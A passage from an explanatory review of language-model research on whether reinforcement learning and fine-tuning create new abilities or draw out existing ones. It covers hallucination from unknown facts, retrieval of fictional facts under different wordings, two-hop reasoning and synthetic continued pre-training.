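The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same produced part of the gain, raising its score to 13.2%. The trained model's later word choices contributed more. When the base model began with "Alright" but used its own preferred words where the two models disagreed, it scored only 14.7%. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate the trained model's pauses for checking, lowered the score to 4.5%.

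The researchers also made the base model's likely answers even likelier, without any reward. This helped on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. The trained model has therefore learned which choices help at particular points in a solution, not just to favor its likeliest choice or use certain words often.

With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the hybrid 67.5%. The usual pass@k comparison of the base and trained models shows no gain from training, but the trained model's choices seem to have helped in the hybrid, where the base model wrote most of the answer. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is probably real (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0 points), but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues don't claim that the hybrid found reasoning unavailable to the base model, since a finite number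 of attempts can't establish that.

Training can also change a model's whole strategy, though the new strategy may not carry over to harder problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model short programs that turn one string of digits into another. The model had to find two inputs that would produce a given output. It could work backwards through the program or try whole strings one after another.

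After reinforcement learning, the model got about 90% right on new programs of the same kind and used derivation 85% of the time. On three harder sets of problems, it used derivation less than half the time. Accuracy fell to 6% on the hardest set, where the inputs and outputs had different lengths. A simple classifier could predict the strategy from the model's internal activity before the model wrote any reasoning, so the model may often have chosen a strategy before examining the problem.

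Pang and Wang then trained another copy on an equal mixture of the original problems and problems with only one solution. This copy used derivation nearly twice as often on the harder sets and was much more accurate, although the added problems were less like the test problems. The first copy's poor results therefore don't show that the base model lacked the ability to solve those problems. The choice of training problems can determine whether a model uses a strategy it has learned.

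### A study with controlled pre-training

Researchers don't know everything that the Qwen and Llama models learned in pre-training, so they can't tell whether a problem is really new to them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by training small models from scratch. (This is Xiang Yue, who did not work on the 2025 paper discussed above.)

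A program generated arithmetic problems with a known number of operations and turned them into stories, for example about animals in a zoo. A model with 100 million weights learned from 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Each copy of the model then went through reinforcement learning on 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. The stages shared no data.

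Every copy of the model had up to 128 attempts at each problem, and the problems had 2–10, 11–14 or 15–20 operations. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved nearly all the problems with 2–10 operations within 128 attempts, some of those with 11–14 and almost none of those with 15–20. An answer counted as correct only if the final number and every intermediate step were right, which largely rules out lucky answers.

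On the 2–10 problems, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. On longer problems, training on the 11–14 range consistently improved pass@128, by up to 42 points. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard didn't extend the range of problems the model could solve in the same way. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reinforcement learning extends ability only when pre-training leaves room for improvement and the training problems are at the edge of the model's ability, where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

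The first condition is partly arithmetic, since a pass@128 score near 100% can't rise much. But it also helps explain why the studies disagree. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers heavily, while many of the studies that found new abilities used artificial tasks that pre-training hardly covers.

Another experiment varied how much of a second type of story the model saw in pre-training. Pre-training included problems with up to 20 operations in the first type, but only two-operation problems in the second. Reinforcement learning then used both types equally, at all lengths. When the second type made up 0.1% of pre-training or less, the model still failed on the longer problems of that type. With 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations. Reinforcement learning therefore needed some earlier exposure to the second type, though a small amount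 was enough.

The researchers also split a fixed amount of computation between reinforcement learning and mid-training, here further text prediction on 11–14 problems. A combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the 15–20 problems. Giving most of the computation to mid-training produced the best one-attempt scores on the 11–14 problems, while giving most of it to reinforcement learning worked best on the hardest ones. Rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as correct answers raised one-attempt scores on the longer problems by another 4 to 5 points.

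This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, because the researchers knew exactly what the base model had trained on. But the longer problems use the same operations as the shorter ones, so the model learned to build longer chains from steps it already knew. The models were also very small and solved only one kind of problem, so the 1% threshold may not apply to larger models trained on ordinary text.

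### Making a one-in-a-thousand answer reliable

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a base model gets each step right half the time. It solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, the model solves the problem about 90% of the time.

One can reasonably call this reuse, since the base model could already do every step and would probably have found the answer within a few thousand attempts. But someone using the base model would need a way to recognise the right answer. Someone using the trained model doesn't need that check, even on problems the model has never seen. Picking one answer out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, and the trained model makes that selection using what it learned from the rewards. For a user who asks once and can't check the answer, this is a new ability.

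Longer problems make it harder to call the gain elicitation. With thirty steps, the same base model would succeed about once in a billion attempts, too rarely to detect with any realistic budget, while the trained model would succeed 74% of the time. The same per-step improvement would therefore count as creation on the thirty-step problem but as elicitation on the ten-step one, where a few thousand attempts would be enough to see the base model succeed. This may be why pass@128 improved in the controlled study only on problems longer than those in pre-training.

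## Question-answer training that mixes known and unknown facts

Zhang, Neubig and Yue knew what their models had learned beforehand because they trained them from scratch. With an ordinary base model, researchers can instead ask each question many times before fine-tuning and sort the facts by how often the model answers correctly. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues introduced this method in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They then varied how many fine-tuning examples contained facts that seemed new to the base model.

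### Sorting facts by prior knowledge

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a collection generated from the Wikidata database, and ask, for example, where a person was born or who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues gave Google's PaLM 2-M base model each question in ten different prompts, each with four worked examples of the same kind of question. For every prompt, they recorded one answer generated by taking the most likely word at each step and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four categories.

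| Category | Base model's answers | Example (correct answer) |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Top answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Top answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Top answer never right, but some sampled answers right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

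About a third of the facts were Unknown. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly, so the labels contain some errors. In a check of 100 answers marked wrong, 90 really were wrong, and the other 10 either paraphrased the reference or were broader or narrower than it.

### Changing the share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,142 questions each and varied only the share of Unknown questions. The test questions covered different subjects, so learning the new facts could not help with them, and any gain on this test comes from reusing knowledge from pre-training.

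The model learned the known examples much faster than the unknown ones. Its accuracy on separate validation questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned all the examples, but its test accuracy had fallen. It fell further when more of the examples were unknown.

A larger share of unknown examples also leaves fewer known ones, which could lower the score by itself. As a control, the researchers deleted the unknown examples and trained on the known ones that remained. Deleting them made almost no difference to accuracy at the early peak. After 50 passes, the copies trained only on known examples had lost very little accuracy and scored well above those trained on the mixture. The unknown examples therefore reduced accuracy, but only once the model learned them.

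A simple formula fits the results quite well (*R*² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

If half the examples are Unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. The accuracy of the copy trained on the half-and-half mix did fall by 4.2 points, from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell, but by less, on kinds of questions that were absent from training.

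A copy trained only on Unknown facts answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly at its early peak, so examples with unfamiliar facts were enough to teach it the format. After 50 passes, it got only 55.8% right.

Training worked best on facts the model partly knew. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave 69.9% accuracy on other MaybeKnown facts, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown ones. The format was the same in both cases and neither training set contained the test facts, so the gain of almost 10 points came from better use of knowledge the model already had, not from learning the format. Gekhman and colleagues therefore agree with the superficial alignment hypothesis that most knowledge comes from pre-training, but disagree that fine-tuning teaches only style.

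### Two stages of learning

The 2024 study used a single model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on three open models, mainly Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and kept other HighlyKnown facts for testing, so they could track old and new facts separately.

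In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93%. As it then began to learn the unknown facts, its accuracy on the held-out known facts fell by about 15 points, to 78.0%. The decline stopped once the model had learned the unknown facts. A copy trained only on known facts had no such decline and ended at 95.8%.

The early gains must come from pre-training, because the base model already answered every held-out question correctly in all 20 trials with worked examples. The later stage included learning new content, since the model went from answering none of the Unknown questions correctly to answering 94.6% of them. But it had trained on these same questions, so the score doesn't show whether it could use the facts when a question was worded differently.

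A single average can hide both changes. Suppose a test mixes old and new facts, and the model knew none of the new ones at its early peak. By the end of training, accuracy has fallen by 15 points on the old facts and risen by about 95 on the new ones. If the test has equal numbers of each, the average rises by 40 points. If only one question in ten is about a new fact, the same model's average falls by 4 points.

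The result also depends on how well the model knew the old facts. On held-out MaybeKnown facts, mixed training lowered accuracy from about 64% to 43%, while known-only training lowered it only to about 60%. On WeaklyKnown facts, known-only training lowered accuracy more, from around 16% to less than 5%, while mixed training left it at about 14%. The known-only control is therefore a good baseline for facts the model knows well, but known-only training can suppress facts that are harder to retrieve.

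Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, showed the same pattern. Their final accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts was about 85–86% after mixed training and 95–97% after training on known facts only.

### Keeping the old facts

Kaplan and colleagues' main remedy is self-distillation, which uses an earlier copy of the model to limit how far training can change its answers.

1. The model trains on the known facts for one pass, which teaches it the format.
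2. The experimenters save a copy, called the teacher, and leave its weights fixed.
3. The model continues training on the mixture, with a penalty for moving its word probabilities away from the teacher's.

The quantity to minimise is

*L* = *L*(task) + λ · KL(teacher ‖ model),

where *L*(task) is the ordinary loss on the answers and λ sets the strength of the KL penalty. With λ = 1, the model learned nearly as many new facts as before and lost only about 2 points from the peak on old ones.

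| Training method | New facts learned | Old facts still answered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Low-rank adapters (best version) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers also preserved the old facts, but the model learned almost no new ones. That may suit a developer who wants to teach only a format.

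To find out why the model did worse on old facts, the experimenters taught it the countries of invented places. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random labels such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all of them, but its score on real places fell by 10.3 points after it learned 10,000 realistic names and by 2.1 points after 10,000 random labels. With a million facts, the score fell by 39 points for realistic names and about 4 for random labels.

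Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. When the model learns a new fact, the score of a possible answer *y* for an old subject changes by

η × (how far the update favours *y*) × ρ,

where η is the learning rate and ρ measures how similar the model's internal representations of the old and new subjects are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece. A random label has little in common with Milan, so learning its country has hardly any effect. A model can thus take up a great many new facts without losing much, and stable scores on old facts don't show that it learned nothing new.

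### Ordinary instruction data

Most fine-tuning examples are longer than a question and a name, and they mix facts with explanation and advice. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 general instructions, its accuracy on held-out facts reached 86.9% and then fell to 79.5%. With self-distillation, accuracy ended at 85.2%. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the test had only 229 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Some of the fall is also probably luck, because 86.9% was the highest score at any point in three training runs.

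In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) sorted the individual claims in such answers into known and unknown. They counted a claim as known if the base model could recall it in response to at least two of five differently worded questions and didn't contradict it too often. They then rewrote the training answers so that all, half or none of the remaining factual claims were known, and tested a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights by having it write 500 short biographies.

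| Known claims in training | Biographies refused | Claims supported, when it answered | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

The model trained on known claims made fewer errors, largely because it refused to write about many people. All three training sets had the same number of refusals, so the difference in how often the models refused must come from the other training answers. But there was almost no difference between the models trained on 50% and 0% known claims, which doesn't fit the steady decline that Gekhman and colleagues found with short questions. The answers in the 0% training set also had fewer claims on average, which Becker and colleagues did not control for.

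### Harm from facts the model has seen

A drop in accuracy on old facts doesn't prove that the training facts were new, as Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) showed in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*. They pre-trained a small model on artificial facts, some of which appeared far more often than others, then taught it to answer questions about some of them. Although every fact had been in pre-training, training on the rarest facts gave accuracy about 10 points lower on held-out questions than training on the most common ones.

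They found a similar difference in a Llama model with 7 billion weights. They trained one copy on questions about well-known subjects and another on questions about obscure ones. In both sets, the answers were always "USA", "soccer" or "actor". On test questions with other answers, the first copy scored 44.5% and the second 37.4%. The model scored 20.1% before this training, so training on obscure facts still helped, but less.

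Ghosal and colleagues think training on obscure examples teaches the model a shortcut. If the model barely associates Edwin Wallock with acting, the easiest way to learn the answer is to give a common occupation for any question about occupation. The copy trained on obscure subjects did attend less to the subject's name. It could still have stored facts about other people but not used them in its answers.

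Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, pre-trained a small model on biographies of 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. The model's knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in the old biographies helped the model recover this knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop.

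The model made no early gain here, unlike in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, probably because the biographies had the same form as in pre-training, so there was no new format to learn. Fine-tuning therefore does not always produce the two-stage curve.

In a separate run, the model had already been trained on all the people but had learned only about half the details about those who appeared less often. Further training on those people raised accuracy to nearly 70%, without a sudden loss elsewhere. This gain is hard to classify because the model may have learned some details for the first time and strengthened others it had already partly stored.

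### When "unknown" means hard to retrieve

The Unknown label has the same uncertainty, since it means only that the base model never gave the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues checked it by testing models on Unknown facts kept out of training. No model trained on a single category or on the natural mix got more than 3.2% right. Practice with the format was therefore not enough to bring these facts out, but the model could still have stored them.

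*Inside-Out*, a later study by Gekhman and colleagues, drew on the same collection and sampled 1,000 answers per question. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The model's internal activity still identified the right answer for about a sixth of these, or 9% of all questions. If the same were true of Kaplan and colleagues' 8,000 Unknown facts, hidden knowledge could account for up to about 16 of the 94.6 points, and at least 78 would be uptake. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different models and kinds of question. The relative gap between internal and expressed knowledge also ranged from 14% in a Llama model to 57% in a Gemma model.

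The label is probably less reliable for the largest models. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models had encoded rare facts only a few points less often than popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points.

Invented facts avoid the problem of wrongly labeling facts as known or unknown. The places Kaplan and colleagues made up were certainly new to the model, which learned them but lost older facts. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught a model about one group of invented people through continued pre-training and held back another group, so wrong labels can't explain their results. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about four attributes, such as a person's university. When all the questions about one attribute concerned people the model had never seen, its accuracy on that attribute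 for familiar people fell by more than half.

Including a small number of known facts near the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy, even though the test facts were not among them. The model must therefore have kept many of the facts it had stopped giving. Zucchet and colleagues also found evidence of real damage. Their model's attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, which they reproduced in a simple network without attention layers. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of the loss they measured may be weaker recall rather than erasure, since a test that counts only correct answers can't distinguish the two.

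## Fictional facts learned in one wording and asked for in another

The capital of a made-up country cannot appear in a base model's pre-training data, so a correct answer about it must come from the fine-tuning data or a lucky guess.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 invented people and pre-trained small models on them from scratch. They trained the models on questions about half of the people, covering details such as birthdays and employers, and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person and question training afterwards, the models answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, according to a follow-up in the same series, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023). With five reworded and reshuffled biographies per person, they answered 96.6%. With one biography per person but the training questions mixed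 in from the start, they answered 86.6%. A model can therefore memorise a text and still be unable to answer questions about it, and training on questions after it has memorised the text may be too late to fix this.

Experiments with invented facts still need a comparison, as Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) found in *FictionalQA*. They had GPT-4o write articles, blog posts and other documents about 100 fictional events, along with questions. They then had GPT-4o try each question with and without the document, and kept only the questions it couldn't answer without the document. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on documents about two-thirds of the events and gave it a four-option multiple-choice test.

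Accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on questions about events in the training documents, and from 30.5% to 43.4% on questions about other events, which the model had never read about. That leaves only half a point of the 13.4-point gain as possible evidence that the model learned facts. It had probably learned what answers in this kind of fiction look like. Poor answer options may have made that easier. For example, "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions, including some that asked for a person's name. Studies that train a model on invented facts therefore also need to test it on invented facts it did not train on.

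### The same new facts after different practice

In their experiment with made-up capitals, Jang and colleagues used a stricter test that required the model to write the answer itself. They created 2,000 country-capital pairs and trained two copies of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million weights, in two stages.

1. Both copies trained on 1,000 of the pairs. One copy saw them only as statements ("The capital of A is B."). The other saw the same pairs in five forms: the statement, a label ("Capital of A: B."), a question, a short dialogue and a command ("Name the capital of A: B."). Both copies got the same amount of text.
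2. Both copies trained on the other 1,000 pairs, using identical text. Every pair appeared only as a statement, about eleven times, scattered through Wikipedia articles.

The researchers then asked for 300 of the capitals from the second stage in eight forms. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over eight repetitions of the whole experiment.

| Request | Practice with statements only | Practice with five forms |
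|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

Both copies had learned the new facts almost perfectly in the trained wording, so the large differences in other wordings must come from the first stage, which contained none of these capitals. A model can therefore learn how to respond to a kind of request before it learns the fact needed for the answer.

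The skill was fairly narrow, though. Neither copy had seen the list entry "- Capital of X:", but it is the practised label with a hyphen in front. "X's capital is" and "X capital:" share no pair of neighbouring tokens with any practised form, and practice helped much less with them. It lowered accuracy on one of the paraphrases. The 97.7% therefore doesn't show that the model could use the facts in any wording.

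### What the earlier practice taught

Weaker learning of the new facts doesn't explain the failure on the list entry. Jang and colleagues found no detectable difference in the probability the two copies assigned to the correct capital in the trained wording. The statement-only copy also stayed at 0.0% on the list entry after four times as much training. It did the same when trained at a fifth of the learning rate until it had learned the statements about as well as before.

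The experimenters also changed the practice facts. In one version, every practice example paired a country with another country's capital. In a second version, the examples were about currencies and included no capitals.

| First-stage practice | "- Capital of X:" | "The capital of X:" |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Five forms, correct capitals | 97.7% | 99.3% |
| Labels with wrong capitals | 63.9% | 72.4% |
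| Labels and statements about currencies | 90.0% | 98.7% |

Practice therefore helped even when its facts were wrong or about another subject. Wrong answers seem to have made it less effective, but the practice with wrong capitals used only one form, and its amount of text was not matched to that of the five-form practice.

When the researchers skipped the five-form stage and instead wrote 1% of the new facts in the five forms, the model got 12.2% of the other new capitals right on the list entry. This rose to 38.1% with 5% of the facts and 74.4% with 20%. When they reworded 5% of the facts as other statements instead, the model got only 0.3% right. A few questions in a fine-tuning set can therefore raise scores on many facts that appear there only as statements.

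This complicates comparisons between model updates. Suppose two companies train different models on the same report, and one model then answers 98% of questions about it while the other answers none. Both models may have learned the report equally well, and the first may have had more practice answering questions.

The size of the effect also depends on the base model. Without the five-form practice, accuracy on the list entry was 4.0% for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights and 4.8% for a Llama model of similar size, but 60.3% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the practice, all three reached 99.7%. Qwen's pre-training data probably already included many such lists and labels. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions may gain even less from this practice, so we shouldn't expect the complete failure at 0.0% from them.

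### Swapping the state before the answer

Jang and colleagues changed the model's internal activity while it was answering to find out why it failed to produce a fact it had learned. Between layers, each token has an internal state, a long list of numbers. The model predicts the next word from the state at the last token, which is "is" in the statement and a colon in the list entry.

The swap has three steps.

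1. The researchers run the request that works, "The capital of X is", and save the state at its last token in an early layer.
2. They run the request that fails, "- Capital of X:", and replace the state at the colon with the saved one.
3. The model continues as usual from there.

In the statement-only copy, putting the state from the statement into the list entry raised accuracy on the list entry from 0.0% to 96.3%. The reverse swap, which put the state from the list entry into the statement, lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. Neither a random state of the same size nor a swap at the country's name restored any accuracy.

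To rule out that the saved state carried the answer, the researchers took the state from a statement about a different country, and accuracy still reached 95.1%. With a state from a sentence about a currency, it was 94.6%. These states contained no information about the capital of X, so the model must have already stored it. The new state only made the model continue as it would after the trained statement, and the name X earlier in the request still determined which capital it gave.

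Much of this depends on the last word. Changing the list entry to "- Capital of X is" gave 94.8% without any swap. The statement-only copy had learned to give the capital after "is" but not after a colon.

A tester who used only the list entry would have concluded that the second stage taught this copy nothing, although the copy had learned nearly every fact. The tester would have made the same mistake with Davidson and colleagues' models, which could recognise new facts before they could produce them. A failed test shows only that the model did not retrieve the fact under those conditions; the model may still have learned it.

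A model's internal state during training can also affect which requests later work. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on the same statements but shifted its state before each answer towards the one produced by forms such as the label, then stopped shifting it after training. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was then 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training and 10.0% after random shifts, with the same facts and sentences each time.

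### Facts that a model recalls but can't combine

A model can answer a reworded question by recalling the fact, but to answer a reasoning question it must also use the fact to work out something else. For example, the models that Dai and colleagues fine-tuned recalled nearly all of the real facts they had learned from a biomedical and an academic database, but correctly answered only 5–18% of the questions that required chaining two of them.

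Since the facts were real, the experimenters checked whether the base models already knew them by asking each model 1,000 of the single-fact questions from each database. No model got more than 6% right, and larger models did no better. This is good evidence that the models knew few of the answers beforehand, but invented facts would have given stronger evidence. One question was which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo. Thousands are, so a base model could give a true answer other than the expected one. The same ambiguity may have lowered some of the chaining scores.

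The main tests taught the models 1,000 facts at once. When the experimenters taught only the facts for a single question, models trained with adapters eventually answered 30–33% of the chaining questions. These successes usually came about five or six passes through the data after the model had memorised the facts, so a test given as soon as recall was perfect would usually have missed them. For most questions, however, neither more training nor a larger model was enough.

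Dai and colleagues think fine-tuning stores new facts in the wrong place. In their account, it puts them in early or late layers, from which the model can recall them directly, but the middle layers combine facts. Once the model answers its training questions correctly, the loss is close to zero, so further training does little to move the facts to the middle layers.

They tested this account by copying the starting item's state between layers. In runs where the model later learned to chain the facts, they looked at the point when it had just memorised them. At least one copy gave the right answer in 73% of these runs on a Llama model and 63% on a Qwen model, while the unaltered models succeeded in only 12% and 5%.

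For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, copying raised chaining accuracy from 7.8% to 44.0%. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 13.2%, and inserting a state from an unrelated question gave 15.0%. But the 44.0% counts a question as solved if any pair of layers worked, and the model's 28 layers make 784 pairs. The unrelated states got only 28 tries, one per layer, so the extra tries may explain some of the difference between 44.0% and 15.0%.

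The remedy they propose makes the middle layer resemble a later one during training. It minimises

*L* = *L*(answer) + λ · ‖*h*(middle) − *h*(late)‖² / ‖*h*(late)‖²,

where *h* is the state at the starting item's name in each layer and λ sets the strength of the added term. Chaining accuracy rose from 8.5% to 16.6% and from 9.6% to 18.7% on two Qwen models, and by about 2 points on two Llama models, while recall stayed near 98%. The training included no chaining questions and no new facts, so the improvement supports the idea that the model could use its stored facts better. Even so, more than four-fifths of the chaining questions remained unanswered.

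### A rival account of the cause

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, disputes this explanation. Shi changed real facts in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, for example by teaching them that gelato came from Portugal. Asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated, one fine-tuned model still said Rome. On 213 questions of this kind, plain fine-tuning gave 30% accuracy on all three models. Dai and colleagues' remedy did worse, at 23%, 11% and 25%, and made the models forget many unrelated facts. Shi's task differed from theirs because it replaced old facts and taught the new ones one case at a time, but the results suggest that the remedy may not work generally.

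Shi argues that fine-tuning stores "Portugal" as a word to output, whereas the second step of reasoning depends on the internal state the model has when it reads about Portugal. When Shi inserted that state at the phrase describing the country, accuracy in one model rose from at most 28% to about 54%. This shows that the second step still works, but it is weaker evidence that the model had stored the new fact in a usable form, because the inserted state also gives the model the result of the first step.

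Training the phrase to produce the right state raised accuracy to between 62% and 71%. The same models had scored only 51–54% on equivalent questions about their original facts, which is a better standard than 100% for judging whether a model can use a new fact. Plain fine-tuning falls about 20 points short of that standard, compared with about 70 points short of 100%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar problem in a small model that they trained from scratch on symbols. The model could combine two facts if its training had included other two-step questions that used the second fact. It always failed if it had seen the second fact only by itself, because its upper layers had learned to answer questions about single facts rather than to reason from an intermediate result.

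### Larger models and less artificial facts

Most of these models are small, and the facts are unusually uniform. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested four models, including the much larger GPT-4o. They taught the models invented marriages and birthplaces, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled the separate facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to say where Russ's spouse was born without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance. A tester who allowed no written reasoning would have missed how well the models could use the facts.

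Balesni and colleagues warn that invented facts can also make models look less capable than they are. When the second fact was a real one learned in pre-training, such as who created a programming language, a Llama model correctly answered about 20% of the two-step questions without writing out its reasoning. It also answered some correctly when both facts were invented but appeared in the same training document.

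Large recent models have a milder form of the same difficulty with facts they learned in pre-training. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with written reasoning turned off, using facts the models knew. They correctly answered at least 94% of questions that combined two or three facts given in the prompt, but only 37–64% of those that combined two facts from memory. A fine-tuned model that does poorly on such questions may therefore still have learned the new facts well.

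## Teaching a small set of new documents by restating them

Experiments with made-up capitals test one short fact at a time. Developers more often want a model to learn real documents, such as a company's manuals, and answer questions about them closed-book, meaning without the documents in the prompt. Continued pre-training on those documents, the obvious method, often teaches the model very little when the collection is small.

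In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on the plain text of QuALITY, a collection of 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. They used validation questions to choose the number of passes over the text and the share of general web text in the training mix. The trained model still scored lower on questions about the documents than it had before training.

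They suggest two reasons. Heavy training on a narrow set of texts may damage the model's general command of English. The documents also present each fact in only a few ways, while a model may need hundreds or thousands. For example, a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. Allen-Zhu and Li's results with invented biographies are consistent with the second reason, since training on five rewordings per person made the facts far easier to retrieve than training on one.

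A subject like linear algebra doesn't have this problem, because the web is full of lecture notes, forum answers and code that present the same ideas in different ways. Synthetic continued pre-training is meant to produce that variety for a subject with only a few documents.

### EntiGraph

Yang, Band and colleagues' method, EntiGraph, has three steps.

1. A language model, the generator, lists the important people, places and concepts in a document.
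2. The generator takes pairs and groups of three from the list and, with the document in its prompt, writes about how they relate to each other.
3. The model under study trains on these texts, with about 10% general web text mixed in to limit forgetting.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote 455 million tokens about the QuALITY documents, 350 times their original length. After the Llama model was trained on this text for two passes, its closed-book score on 4,609 four-option questions rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. The score grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text. It rose more slowly with simple paraphrases, which the researchers stopped generating at 38 million tokens.

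It may seem odd that restating documents helps, since it adds no facts. Yang, Band and colleagues offer a simplified model in which a document states relations between some pairs of entities, and training memorises only what the text states. Suppose one chapter has Ann as Ben's sister and another has Ben hiring Carl. A generated text about Ann and Carl would state that Ann's brother hired Carl, which the model would otherwise have to work out by combining two facts. If *p* is the share of pairs that the documents relate directly, the share the model knows after *t* generated texts is about

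*p* + *C* · (1 − Σₖ μ(*k*)(1 − *a*ₖ)^*t*),

where *C* depends on how many pairs a chain of stated relations connects. The pairs fall into groups, with μ(*k*) the share in group *k* and *a*ₖ the chance that one text covers a given pair in that group. The term (1 − *a*ₖ)^*t* is the chance that a pair still hasn't come up after *t* texts. Knowledge therefore grows quickly at first, then slowly, and stops at a ceiling set by what one can deduce from the documents. The formula fits the QuALITY scores closely, but a formula with this many adjustable quantities would fit most smooth curves.

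### SPA and Active Reading

*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the entity lists with seven fixed prompts, one each for key concepts, a mind map, implications, questions that need critical thinking, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. The generator applies each prompt to each document many times.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) instead had the generator propose ways to study each document, such as drawing up a timeline for a historical period, and then apply them. The table gives closed-book scores for all three methods, with a dash where the researchers did not run a comparison.

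| Method and test | Generated text | Base model | Raw text | Paraphrase | Generated questions | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph, QuALITY | 455M tokens | 39.5% | Below base | Below EntiGraph | See below | 56.2% |
| SPA, QuALITY | 455M tokens | 39.3% | – | – | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| SPA, SQuAD (200 Wikipedia passages) | 120M tokens | 31.3% | – | 86.9% | 89.6% | 91.3% |
| SPA, MultiHop-RAG (609 articles), Qwen | 15M tokens | 60.9% | – | – | – | 86.6% |
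| SPA, MultiHop-RAG, Llama | 15M tokens | 73.2% | – | – | – | 88.4% |
| Active Reading, SimpleWikiQA (rare Wikipedia facts) | 4B words | 7.4% | 15.9% | 25.7% | 47.9% | 63.3% |
| Active Reading, FinanceBench (facts from company filings) | 4B words | 3.9% | 18.4% | 43.9% | 44.2% | 66.2% |

On SQuAD, the trained model scored 91.4% without the passages, as well as the base model did with them. This took 3,200 generated texts per passage. The score was 58.2% with five and 70.7% with 27. Paraphrase came within 5 points of SPA here, so the quantity of text mattered much more than the choice of prompts.

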